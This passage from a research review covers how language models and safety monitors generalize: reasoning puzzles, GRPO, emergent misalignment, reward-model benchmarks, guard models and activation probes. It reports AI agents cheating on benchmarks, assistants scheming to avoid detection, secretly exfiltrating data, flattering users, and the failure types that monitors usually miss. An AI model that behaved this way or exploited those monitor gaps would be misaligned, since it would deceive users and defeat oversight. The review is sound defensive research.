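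All of these models had been trained only on letter puzzles, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on two large public models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first confirmed that the models gave random answers to DataAlchemy problems, then fine-tuned them on the artificial data. Both scored 100% in-distribution. On new combinations, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, and on new operations both scored zero. After training on two-step problems, neither solved any one-step problems, and the best result on three-step problems was 0.26%. With 5% noise, LLaMA's score fell to 32.30% and Qwen's to 9.96%.

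This check shows that size and ordinary pretraining do not prevent the failure, at least after heavy training on one narrow format. Each model trained for 24,000 updates on batches of 128, or about three million examples, and training on that scale may well override more flexible behavior the model had before. The check also used the same letter puzzles, so it did not test reasoning on natural tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is a form of pattern matching and not genuine inference, a much broader claim than these experiments support.

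### Putting the withheld factor back

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen data was generally enough for a model to learn a new combination of operations. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such exposure more systematically in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method for problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

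GRPO's benefits vary widely between public models. Ni and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 31.2 points on a mathematics benchmark and 5.2 points on a pharmacological one. For Llama-3.1-8B the gains were 1.4 and 16.7 points. Since the developers have not disclosed their pretraining data in full, nobody can say whether earlier exposure explains the difference. Ni and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with about 45 million parameters, in three stages:

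1. **Pretraining** on 67 million examples, with a controlled share of the otherwise withheld cases, starting from zero.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning** on 2,000 examples, none of them from the withheld cases.
3. **GRPO** on 1,000 examples, which came either from the familiar cases or from the withheld ones.

The problems resemble DataAlchemy's. One operation replaces each character according to a fixed mapping, and the other moves the first character to the end. Four datasets each isolate one factor:

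| Factor | Familiar cases | Withheld cases | Result without exposure in pretraining | Gain from GRPO with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | One or two replacements | Three replacements | 0%, even after GRPO | 8 to 39 points, rising with the share |
| Input length | Five or six characters | Seven characters | 0%, even after GRPO | Up to 21 points |
| Token representation | One set of symbols | A second set with matching rules | 0%, even after GRPO | Up to 30 points |
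| Composition | The same operation twice | One operation, then the other | 0%, even after GRPO | Up to 10 points |

Pretraining often mattered more than GRPO. When composite problems made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, or about 1.7 million examples, accuracy on them rose from 0% to 75%, and GRPO then added at most ten percentage points.

GRPO on familiar cases improved accuracy on withheld cases only when the two were closely related. Training on two-step problems improved accuracy on three-step problems for models whose pretraining had included some three-step problems, but training on one-step problems did not. Training on one set of symbols reduced accuracy on the other set, and the models failed on strings with even one unfamiliar symbol, both before and after GRPO.

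The rule that GRPO needs earlier exposure had one exception. Models pretrained only on two-step and three-step problems scored 0% on one-step problems, but GRPO on one-step problems raised their score by about six points. Ni and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that longer problems already contain single steps.

Their theory shows why a little exposure can matter so much. For a given problem, let *Q* be the total probability that the model assigns to correct answers before GRPO. In an idealised version of the training, which rewards correct answers and penalises drifting away from the original model, that probability becomes

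*aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*),

where *a* is greater than 1 and grows as the penalty gets weaker. Suppose *a* is 100. If *Q* is 1%, training raises it to about 50%. If *Q* is 0.01%, training raises it to only about 1%, and if *Q* is zero it stays at zero. At 90% there is little left to gain. A measured accuracy of 0% can come from either of the two lowest cases, which is why the one-step exception does not contradict the formula. But the formula treats each problem separately, so it does not predict whether practice on two-step problems will help with three-step ones.

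One of the input-length experiments shows that a split can easily measure the wrong thing. Ni and colleagues also tested models on strings shorter than those in training. The models often got most of the output right but wrote the wrong number of padding symbols, which are added to make every string the same length. Exact-match scoring counted these answers as failures, and GRPO could not fix these errors. The two research teams share an author and use almost the same operations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

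### Emergent misalignment in two synthetic worlds

The experiments so far withhold a skill and test whether the model acquires it anyway. Safety researchers also want to know how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the data it was learned from. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In earlier work, models fine-tuned only on insecure code endorsed extremist politics.

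Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied this effect in natural language and in two synthetic worlds, using the same kind of grid for both. Each prompt has a domain (its topic) and a task (what the model has to do).

The natural-language grid combines three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation) to make 12 cells. The researchers fine-tuned public models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful replies from one cell, such as advice to stop taking an antidepressant without seeing a doctor. They then tested each model on all 12 cells. Another language model judged the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned if it was both harmful and coherent.

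In the synthetic worlds, units called steps stand in for ideas. Each step has a small grammar that can generate several token strings for it, much as people can phrase one idea in several ways. A domain is a set of 16 steps with probabilities for moving from one to the next, and a prompt is a random walk of three to six steps. A task is a rule for choosing which of those steps to give as the answer, and each rule has two variants. In one task, for example, the answer is the last step of the walk under variant 1 and the first step under variant 2.

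Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model, GPT-2, from scratch on both variants. They then fine-tuned it on variant 1 in every cell, and finally on variant 2 in a single cell for only eight or ten updates. Variant 1 stands for good behaviour and variant 2 for bad behaviour, though neither is harmful. World 1 has five domains and six tasks. World 2 has ten domains and twelve tasks, some of which have controlled degrees of similarity, and it excludes two domains from training entirely.

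In both settings, misalignment depended more on the task than on the domain. In World 1, training on variant 2 of one task in one domain raised the rate of variant 2 on that task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. The rate hardly changed on a task with a very different rule. In natural language, misalignment was typically highest when the test task matched the training task. The training task also mattered more than the training domain. For the public model OLMo-3-7B, average misalignment over the 12 cells ranged from 45.5% to 47.9% across training domains and from 24.2% to 62.7% across training tasks.

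Most of the other findings come from only one setting:

| Finding | Synthetic worlds | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment follows task more than domain | Found in both worlds | Found in three models |
| Tasks the model has learned well spread misalignment further | Found across six tasks | No comparable test |
| More variant 2 in pretraining widens the spread for a hard task | Found | No comparable test |
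| Prompts that leave more room for a plausible harmful reply get more of them | No comparable test | Found |
| Good data from almost any cell reverses the misalignment | No comparable test | Found |

Askin and colleagues say that the effect of pretraining on natural-language models is still an open question, because testing it would require pretraining large models many times. They also report that a single direction in a model's internal activations can steer the misalignment in both settings, but the figure they cite comes from World 1. There, adding the direction to the well-behaved model cut variant 1's share of answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting it from the misaligned model raised that share only from 55% to 64%.

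The shared pattern may have different causes in the two settings. In the synthetic worlds, each task has its own answer rule, which applies in every domain. A model that learns to swap the rule for one task will therefore apply the change in every domain, while its answers on unrelated tasks stay the same. Natural-language misalignment spread more broadly across tasks, and other researchers have linked it to a general change in the model's persona, which the synthetic worlds cannot represent. The agreement is still useful because the researchers could vary the similarity of tasks and domains directly in World 2 and saw the same ordering.

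### What carries over to large models

Artificial worlds are useful for identifying causes. Ni and colleagues controlled all of the training data, so when they changed the share of composite problems in pretraining and accuracy rose from 0% to 75%, they could attribute the rise to that change. Nobody can run the same test on a public model whose pretraining data are unknown.

The experiments also prove that these failures are possible. In CoinRun, an agent kept its skills in a new situation but pursued the wrong goal. In DataAlchemy, a model with a perfect in-distribution score failed completely on a new combination of operations it already knew. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that good performance in training guarantees good behaviour elsewhere, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its own assistant will fail.

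The percentages from small models do not predict those of deployed models, because they depend heavily on what each model was trained on. If the customer service company fine-tunes a large public model only on successful tool calls, the model's pretraining data probably still included thousands of error messages, complaints about lost bookings and apologies from support staff. A small model trained from scratch might report 0% of failed bookings, while the company's assistant might report most of them.

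This exposure also makes a good score hard to interpret. An assistant that handles failed calls well may have generalised from successful ones, or it may be repeating something from pretraining that would not help with a newer kind of failure. Exposure can also do harm. In World 2, raising the share of variant 2 in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread of misalignment for the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, even though every model was then trained on variant 1. It made little difference for the easiest task.

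Defenders of artificial worlds reply that the mechanism transfers, though nobody should expect the percentages to. Zhao and colleagues argue on these grounds that their principles extend to large pretrained models, which they say do well near their training distribution and fall back on familiar patterns away from it. This is plausible, but hard to test without knowing what a model's training distribution contains. If a large model solves an unfamiliar problem, a defender can always say that something similar must have been in the training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully measure how far a test question is from a public model's training data.

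Their theorem doesn't fill the gap either. Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it limits the test error to the training error plus a measure of how far apart the training and test distributions are. With a completely held-out split, that measure alone is 200%, so the bound doesn't rule out any test error.

The reply is much stronger when a mechanism leads to a specific prediction that researchers can check on natural data. One such prediction, that misalignment follows the task more than the domain, held for three public models. If the company finds that bad training data taught its assistant to give false confirmations for flights, this prediction implies that it should check confirmations for hotels before summaries of flight policies. The claim that models fail away from their training data doesn't help the company decide what to check unless it can tell which cases are far from that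 data. Researchers can partly control for exposure by inventing material that a pretrained model cannot have seen, as Zhao and colleagues did, or by restricting the training data, as Feng and colleagues did for safety monitors.

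## Safety benchmarks that hold out types of failure

Some safety benchmarks hold out whole types of failure from the training data. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at something similar with reward models. People can check whether a grocery list makes a healthy meal, but they may be unable to check whether an AI system's research is sound. A developer could train a reward model on answers that people can check and hope that it also correctly judges answers they can't. Nobody can test this directly, so Clymer and colleagues built easier versions of the same generalization problem, which they compare to the wind tunnels engineers use to test aircraft parts.

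### GENIES

Each of the 69 distribution shifts pairs a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. Every item has an instruction and two responses, and the reward model has to pick the response that follows the instruction better. Six of the eight categories of shift involve a large change, such as from easy problems to hard ones, from English to Spanish, or from Python code to American history. The other two test for particular mistakes, such as preferring shorter responses or ones that imitate human biases. ChatGPT generated 24 of the 68 datasets and part of another 33.

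A model with a low score on the target may lack the ability to do better, or it may have the ability and not use it. Clymer and colleagues distinguish these cases with a measure called elicitation,

El = *S* / *T*,

where *S* is the model's accuracy on the target after training on the source, and *T* is its accuracy after training on examples from the target itself. Suppose a reward model trained on English gets 60% of the Spanish items right. If training on Spanish raises that only to 63%, elicitation is 95%, and the trouble is that the model knows little Spanish. If training on Spanish raises it to 96%, elicitation is 62.5%, and the model could have judged the Spanish answers but didn't.

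The measure makes weak models look better than they are, because guessing gets half the items right. For the model that knows little Spanish, random guessing would give an elicitation of 79%. Clymer and colleagues therefore also report differential elicitation, (*S* − *Z*)/*T*, where *Z* is the accuracy of always picking the response with the lower perplexity, which needs no fine-tuning.

Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. After training on Python problems, it reached 87% elicitation on American history, which may suggest that it learned to follow instructions in general, but the results on the probing shifts are evidence against this. A model trained on history questions picked the right response 12.4% of the time when instructions asked for an unhelpful answer, although training on such instructions raised this to 100%. Another model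 preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned $100 for disobeying.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models favour personas that resemble internet text, such as a helpful and agreeable person, over responses that follow the instruction. LLaMA-30B agreed with a rule that picks the lower-perplexity response on 70% of the test items, and with the correct answer on 66%. It is unclear why. If the models had learned low perplexity as a shortcut, they should have relied on it most where it worked best in training, but the correlation between their reliance on it and its success in training was only 0.2.

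The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of the 69 shifts, chosen because they are diverse and standard fine-tuning does poorly on them. The best technique on it was Mass Mean Shift, which averages a model's internal activations over good responses and over bad ones, and takes the difference as a direction. It then selects whichever new response lies further along that direction. Its average differential elicitation was 12%, compared with 4% for standard fine-tuning and a ceiling of about 48%. Its accuracy was near chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. Compared with guessing, it did worst on questions that ask for a wrong answer.

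Even Mass Mean Shift's lead over fine-tuning overstates how well it did. In the shift-by-shift results, about two thirds of the lead comes from a single shift, in which the better response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. On that shift, the fine-tuned model did no better than the low-perplexity rule. Mass Mean Shift beat the rule by 63 points, but random guessing would have beaten it by 52.

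Across all 69 shifts, the accuracy of a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.95 with that of the 30-billion model, and the correlation for a 3-billion model was 0.74. A developer could use smaller, cheaper models to predict which shifts a somewhat larger model will handle poorly, though these sizes span only a factor of ten.

These models are old, but newer reward models have related problems. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) finds that existing reward models still generalise poorly. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to people who prefer different styles, and the best of 24 models got 69.97% of the comparisons right.

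### A restricted training set

GENIES controls the data used for fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues applied the same control to guard models, which are monitors made by training a language model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), allows a monitor to use only a pretrained language model and two training sets. The restriction keeps the benchmark from going out of date, because MOOD's training sets stay the same even though developers will probably train their next models against any newly published failure.

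One of the sets has 533,620 examples of ordinary instruction-following. The other has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues made these conversations by taking prompts from a public dataset, telling a language model how harmful to make its reply, and having another model score how harmful the reply was.

The restriction doesn't cover pretraining data, which very likely include insecure code, flattery and much else that counts as new in the test. Feng and colleagues accept this, but argue that models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mostly from later training. The models' low scores support this argument, since whatever was in the pretraining data was not enough for them to do well.

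### Adding a detector for unfamiliar conversations

A guard model estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues paired one with detectors that estimate whether the conversation is unlike the training data, on the theory that an unfamiliar conversation is worth checking even if the guard model doesn't flag it.

Their perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. Its score is the average perplexity per token of a new conversation. The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's internal activations at the last token. It fits a multivariate normal distribution, with mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ, to the activations from safe training conversations. A new conversation with activations *z* gets the score

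D(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ*)).

With a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations between the new value and the average. With thousands of activations, Σ<sup>−1</sup> also corrects for those that tend to rise and fall together.

The scores are on different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's outputs are much smaller. Feng and colleagues therefore combine them as a weighted sum:

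S<sub>combined</sub>(*x*) = S<sub>guard</sub>(*x*) + *λ* · S<sub>OOD</sub>(*x*).

Suppose *λ* is 0.05 and the alarm threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 60 gets 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 and passes. Another with the same guard score and a distance of 90 gets 5.5 and raises the alarm. They choose the largest *λ* that doesn't lower recall on unsafe conversations from the training distribution, then set the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on safe conversations from the same distribution. They tune nothing on the held-out failures.

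The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters.

| Held-out failure | What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised, for instance in a cipher | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Uses a tool that doesn't exist, or claims that a failed call succeeded | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
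| Hidden tool calls | Secretly takes an action, such as emailing the user's data to someone | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Lavishes praise on the user, even one who claims to have killed 13 people | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
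| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Jailbreaks, insecure code and the two tool failures involve unusual prompts. For scheming, sycophancy and controlling, the prompts resemble those in training and only the replies are new.

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and scheming. They did little for the tool failures and insecure code, where every monitor in the table missed more than nine cases in ten. Feng and colleagues found a plausible reason by examining perplexity token by token. A sycophantic reply has a high average perplexity because it is full of unlikely words of praise, while a false report of success is made up mostly of ordinary words, so its few surprising tokens barely raise the average.

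### What the average leaves out

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors. These averages cover eight test sets, one of which contains unsafe conversations from the training distribution. Both monitors catch about 91% of those conversations, but this doesn't measure how well they catch unfamiliar failures. The rule for choosing *λ* also prevents recall on that set from falling. Over the seven held-out failures alone, average recall is lower, at 31.3% and 39.2%, but the detectors help slightly more, adding 7.9 points instead of 6.9.

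With only seven failures, even the corrected average is very uncertain. If we treat them as a random sample of the failures a monitor might encounter, the 95% interval for the guard model's mean recall runs from about 2% to 61%. But Feng and colleagues chose the failures, often because researchers or journalists had already drawn attention to them. The controlling set, for example, goes back to the Bing chatbot that in 2023 told a reporter to leave his wife.

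Comparisons between monitors are more reliable, because both are tested on the same seven types of failure and the differences in difficulty largely cancel. Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised recall on all seven, by an average of 6.8 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 12.3 points. Using both detectors gave a larger average gain, but the interval is −0.4 to 16.2 points because the effect ranged from a 24-point gain on jailbreaks to a small loss on hidden tool calls. MOOD is therefore better evidence that the Mahalanobis detector helps than of how much any monitor will catch.

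The gain also depends on how many false alarms a company can tolerate. Averaged across the eight sets, the Mahalanobis detector adds about one point at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 12 points at 2%.

Feng and colleagues also claim that a small guard model with detectors can match or beat one 20 times larger without them. This holds for the Qwen2.5 models. Over the seven held-out failures, the 1.5-billion-parameter version with both detectors averages 29.9%, compared with 28.5% for the 32-billion version alone. But the 2-billion version of Gemma 2 with both detectors averages 27.4%, less than the 32.9% for the 27-billion version alone. Two families of models are too few to settle the claim.

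### Leakage audits

A restricted training set is useful only if it contains none of the held-out failures, and even a little leakage can matter. Clymer and colleagues found that, in some of the GENIES shifts, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the target distribution completely changed how the model generalised.

Feng and colleagues audited MOOD for leakage. They described the property that makes each test set unfamiliar, such as the assistant flattering the user far beyond simple encouragement, and had a language model check samples of the training and test conversations for it. The model detected the property in at least 92.8% of the sampled conversations from each test set. In the samples of the guard model's training data, the share was below 1.5% for five of the seven failures, 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling. They attribute most of the matches in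 the training data to mistakes by the language model.

That may be right, but controlling is also the failure that the guard model caught most often, and some of its 82.7% recall there could come from having seen similar replies in training. More matches didn't always go with higher recall, since sycophancy had the fewest matches and the second-highest recall. Still, a cautious reader might exclude controlling, which leaves the guard model with an average recall of only 22.8% over the other six failures.

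Other audits look for exact copies. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored), holds out whole data sources and compares prompts by their hashes, short codes computed from the text that are the same for identical prompts. This takes little compute, and the matches it finds are almost always correct, but it misses paraphrases because changing even one comma produces a different hash. A judging model can recognise paraphrases, but it makes errors like those Feng and colleagues report. A benchmark author could easily run both checks.

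Neither check works well against someone who writes new training data to resemble the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to improve scores on safety benchmarks. Although the agents never saw the test items, monitoring caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. One common method was to build training data that imitated the benchmark. Enforcing the rules required a monitor that read the agents' code, as well as a comparison of datasets.

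### Whether more varied training data solves the problem

A developer could object that MOOD's monitors train on an artificially narrow set of failures. Commercial guard models train on many more types, and perhaps enough variety teaches a model to recognise new ones. Feng and colleagues tested whether it does by adding some of the held-out failures to the training data.

They compared two arrangements. For the "union", they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one additional failure, and counted a test conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model on the original data plus all six additional failures. In both arrangements, they left the failure under test out of training. If all-but-one does better, the model has learned something from the variety of failures that it couldn't learn from them one at a time.

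| Failure under test | Original training data | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

All-but-one was clearly ahead of the union for scheming and hidden tool calls. For the other types of failure, the two were close or the union was ahead. Feng and colleagues trained six models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the result for scheming held for all six, but the result for hidden tool calls did not hold for all of them. The best recall for insecure code in any model was only 10.2%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on variety alone.

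That conclusion is fair, but their comparison probably understates the value of variety. They set the threshold for each guard model separately, at 1% false alarms. Six models together could therefore flag up to 6% of safe conversations, an advantage the single all-but-one model doesn't have. Variety also raises average recall over the seven failures from 31.3% with the original data to 51.8% with all-but-one, a much larger gain than the detectors gave. Some of that gain comes from similarities between failures. Adding hidden tool calls to the training data alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, while none of the other five raised it above 2.4%. A company whose monitor has never seen any kind of tool failure shouldn't expect the same benefit.

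### False alarms in Swahili

Unfamiliar conversations are usually harmless, so flagging them causes false alarms. To measure how many, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector.

Suppose the customer service company handles 10,000 harmless conversations a day in English and then opens an office in Kenya, which adds 300 in Swahili. At these rates, the Mahalanobis monitor would raise about 100 false alarms on the English conversations and 295 on the Swahili ones.

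Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the training data that define what is normal for the detector reduced the false positive rate to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. Developers could handle each new kind of harmless conversation in the same way, by reading a few flagged conversations and adding the harmless ones to the training data.

But 7.6% is more than seven times the rate the threshold is supposed to give, and Swahili is an easy case because everybody can see what changed. A released assistant encounters new products, slang, file formats and jokes all at once, and someone has to find each pattern among the alarms. Feng and colleagues also didn't test unsafe conversations in Swahili. Once the detector treats the language as normal, it may be less likely to flag a new failure in it.

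### Topics, sources and facts

Monitors do much better when a benchmark holds out a topic but keeps the type of failure the same. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier for unsafe prompts. When the researchers removed four randomly chosen risk topics from its training data, it still recognised unsafe prompts about as well as before for three of the four. A request for help with an unfamiliar crime still resembles requests for help with other crimes, whereas a false booking confirmation looks nothing like the harmful replies in MOOD's training data. Behaviour also seems to spread across topics predictably. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues could estimate how often a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice would give unsafe advice on home repairs from how often it did so on medicine.

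So a guard model that passes a test on new topics may still miss a new type of failure, and "unseen risks" could describe a test of either. *ProGuard* (2025) uses the phrase for a third task. It deletes half the categories from a list of risks and asks a model whether an unsafe item belongs to any that remain. Most models did poorly on this task, which measures whether a model can tell that an item falls outside the list. A model could fail it and still recognise that the item is unsafe.

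Chen and colleagues held out benchmarks rather than types of failure. Their agents worked on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and improved scores on three to five benchmarks for each. The researchers then tested the leading method for each failure on another benchmark for that failure, and it beat the untrained model in all ten cases. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is good evidence that a fix for sycophancy can work on sycophancy in a new format, but it doesn't show that the fix would help with a failure that nobody had listed.

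*SAGE-Eval* (2025) tests existing language models, so it couldn't hold anything out of their training. It expands 104 safety facts into 10,428 scenarios, about 100 for each fact. A model may know that whole grapes can choke a toddler, for example, and still suggest them for a packed lunch. The best model at the time passed 58% of the facts. This score depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose a model handles each scenario correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. If it had to handle all 100 scenarios correctly to pass a fact, it would pass only 37% of the facts. If 90 were enough, it would pass practically all of them. The share of facts passed therefore doesn't estimate how often users get a dangerous answer.

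### Real data in these benchmarks

Neither GENIES nor MOOD has been checked against real deployment data. Some GENIES datasets contain text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as comments from an internet debating forum. This text is less artificial than text from ChatGPT, but it doesn't come from conversations with a released assistant. Clymer and colleagues treat success on the GENIES distribution shifts as a reason to expect success where people can't check the answers, but they acknowledge that success there is hard to measure.

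MOOD's test conversations come from published jailbreak and coding datasets or were generated by the researchers. Several of its failures have happened in real products, so the types are realistic even if the examples are invented. The recall figures would apply to deployment only if real sycophancy or scheming resembled the generated examples. A model instructed to flatter may well write more blatant replies than a released assistant produces by accident, in which case the monitors would catch a smaller share of the real ones. The *SAGE-Eval* scenarios were also generated from a list of facts rather than taken from real user questions.

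The false positive rate is just as uncertain. MOOD fixes it at 1% on safe conversations that resemble the training data, but ordinary customers' conversations don't come from that distribution. A company could measure its own alarm rate by running the monitor on a week of traffic, without first finding any real failures. Measuring recall is much harder, because someone would have to find the failures that the monitor missed.

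## Activation probes trained on synthetic conversations

Experiments with activation probes come closer to testing on real data than the guard-model benchmarks do. Developers usually train probes on generated conversations. They can then test the probes on conversations that others collected for another purpose and measure how far the score falls. Probes are also small enough for one researcher to train thousands, changing the training data each time.

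### How to train a probe

Suppose the customer service company wants a probe that detects false confirmations. It would proceed as follows:

1. Generate equal numbers of conversations with honest and false replies, and label them.
2. Run each conversation through the assistant and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. For each token these are a list of numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, a public model with 70 billion parameters, has 8,192 of them.
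3. Give each token a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results.
4. Combine the token scores into one score for the conversation, for instance by averaging them.
5. Adjust the weights until false replies score high and honest ones score low, leaving the assistant itself unchanged.
6. Choose the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

For a probe that averages, the training looks for weights *θ* that make

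*p* = σ((1/*S*) Σ *θ* · *a*<sub>s</sub>)

close to 1 for false replies and close to 0 for honest ones. Here *a*<sub>s</sub> is the list of activations at token *s*, *S* is the number of tokens, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any score to a number between 0 and 1.

The assistant already computes its activations, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation. But a probe with 8,192 weights can separate almost any 8,000 conversations into two groups, even if they are labeled at random, so a perfect score on the training data is weak evidence that the probe works.

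### High-stakes conversations

Besides filtering out telltale words, McKenzie and colleagues balanced the roughly 8,000 messages they used to train their high-stakes probes. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations about similar people, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another teacher's class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the messages in a pair as similar as it could. The researchers varied the language, length, tone and style of the pairs so that none of these would reveal the stakes. They also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and dropped those it rated between 4 and 7.

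The balancing was imperfect, since a classifier that only counted words was 88.9% accurate on the training data. The probe did far better than a word-based classifier on outside data, so it had learned more than vocabulary, but single words could still cause errors. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

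They also ran held-out splits within the synthetic data, training the probe on one language, length, tone or style and testing it on the others. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The AUROC was above 0.99 on the synthetic test set but averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, a drop that the held-out splits did not predict. The share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from less than 1 in 100 to more than 8 in 100.

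| Dataset | Contents | Origin | Average length (tokens) | Difference in word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | Messages about invented situations | Generated | 98.7 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant, many with harmful requests | Collected | 275.7 | 1.77 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | Collected | 784.5 | 1.76 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | Collected | 327.9 | 2.50 |
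| ToolACE | Conversations with an assistant that calls tools | Generated | 804.1 | 2.11 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | Collected | 169.7 | 1.81 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to provoke harmful replies | Collected | 22.8 | 0.82 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the outside data from the training data, Σ P<sub>outside</sub>(*w*) log(P<sub>outside</sub>(*w*)/P<sub>train</sub>(*w*)), over the 5,000 most frequent tokens *w*. It is zero when each token is as frequent in one dataset as in the other. The longest synthetic messages had about 200 words, so the length split covered only a small part of the range of message lengths in the outside data.

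The probe didn't always score lower on datasets with a larger measured difference from the synthetic data. Aya is the closest outside dataset in word use, but the probe's AUROC was 0.90 on Aya and 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF. Some of the gap may come from the labels, which GPT-4o supplied for every dataset. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 75% of the Aya cases they checked and 89% of the HH-RLHF cases.

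Synthetic datasets can have different distributions. Language models generated ToolACE, but its word use is about as far from the synthetic training data as that of the human-written datasets. The probe missed many high-stakes cases in ToolACE because the stakes depended on what the assistant was for. For example, quoting a stock price is routine in a chat but can be high-stakes when an agent supplies prices to a trading firm.

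None of the six datasets is a sample of deployment traffic. McKenzie and colleagues made each one half high-stakes and half low-stakes, and dropped the ambiguous cases. A released assistant also gets ambiguous messages, which a probe would probably classify less accurately.

### Text the monitored model did not write

GPT-4o wrote the training messages, but the probe read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers call such data off-policy because the monitored model didn't write it. This may matter little for detecting stakes, which are a property of the situation, but it could matter more for detecting lies. If GPT-4o writes a false confirmation and the company runs it through its own assistant, the probe learns from the assistant's activations while it processes a lie GPT-4o wrote. Those activations may differ from the ones the assistant has when it produces a lie itself.

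Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* that the effect of the generation method "varies greatly by behaviour", according to Checkervarty (2026) in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. The effect was largest for behaviours that depend on the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. A false confirmation plausibly belongs in this group, because it can match a true one word for word. Kirch, Dower and colleagues also concluded that closing a gap between domains may take much more varied training data.

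### Long prompts and long conversations at Google

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes against the changes Google expects in real use. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts wrote or selected the short attack prompts, and the ordinary prompts include user traffic with personal details removed. The long prompts are partly artificial, because the researchers surrounded coding and attack requests with public code. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and turn malicious over several messages, are synthetic.

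Most of the probes were trained without long prompts, because storing their activations takes a lot of space. The validation data used to set the alarm thresholds contained only short prompts.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
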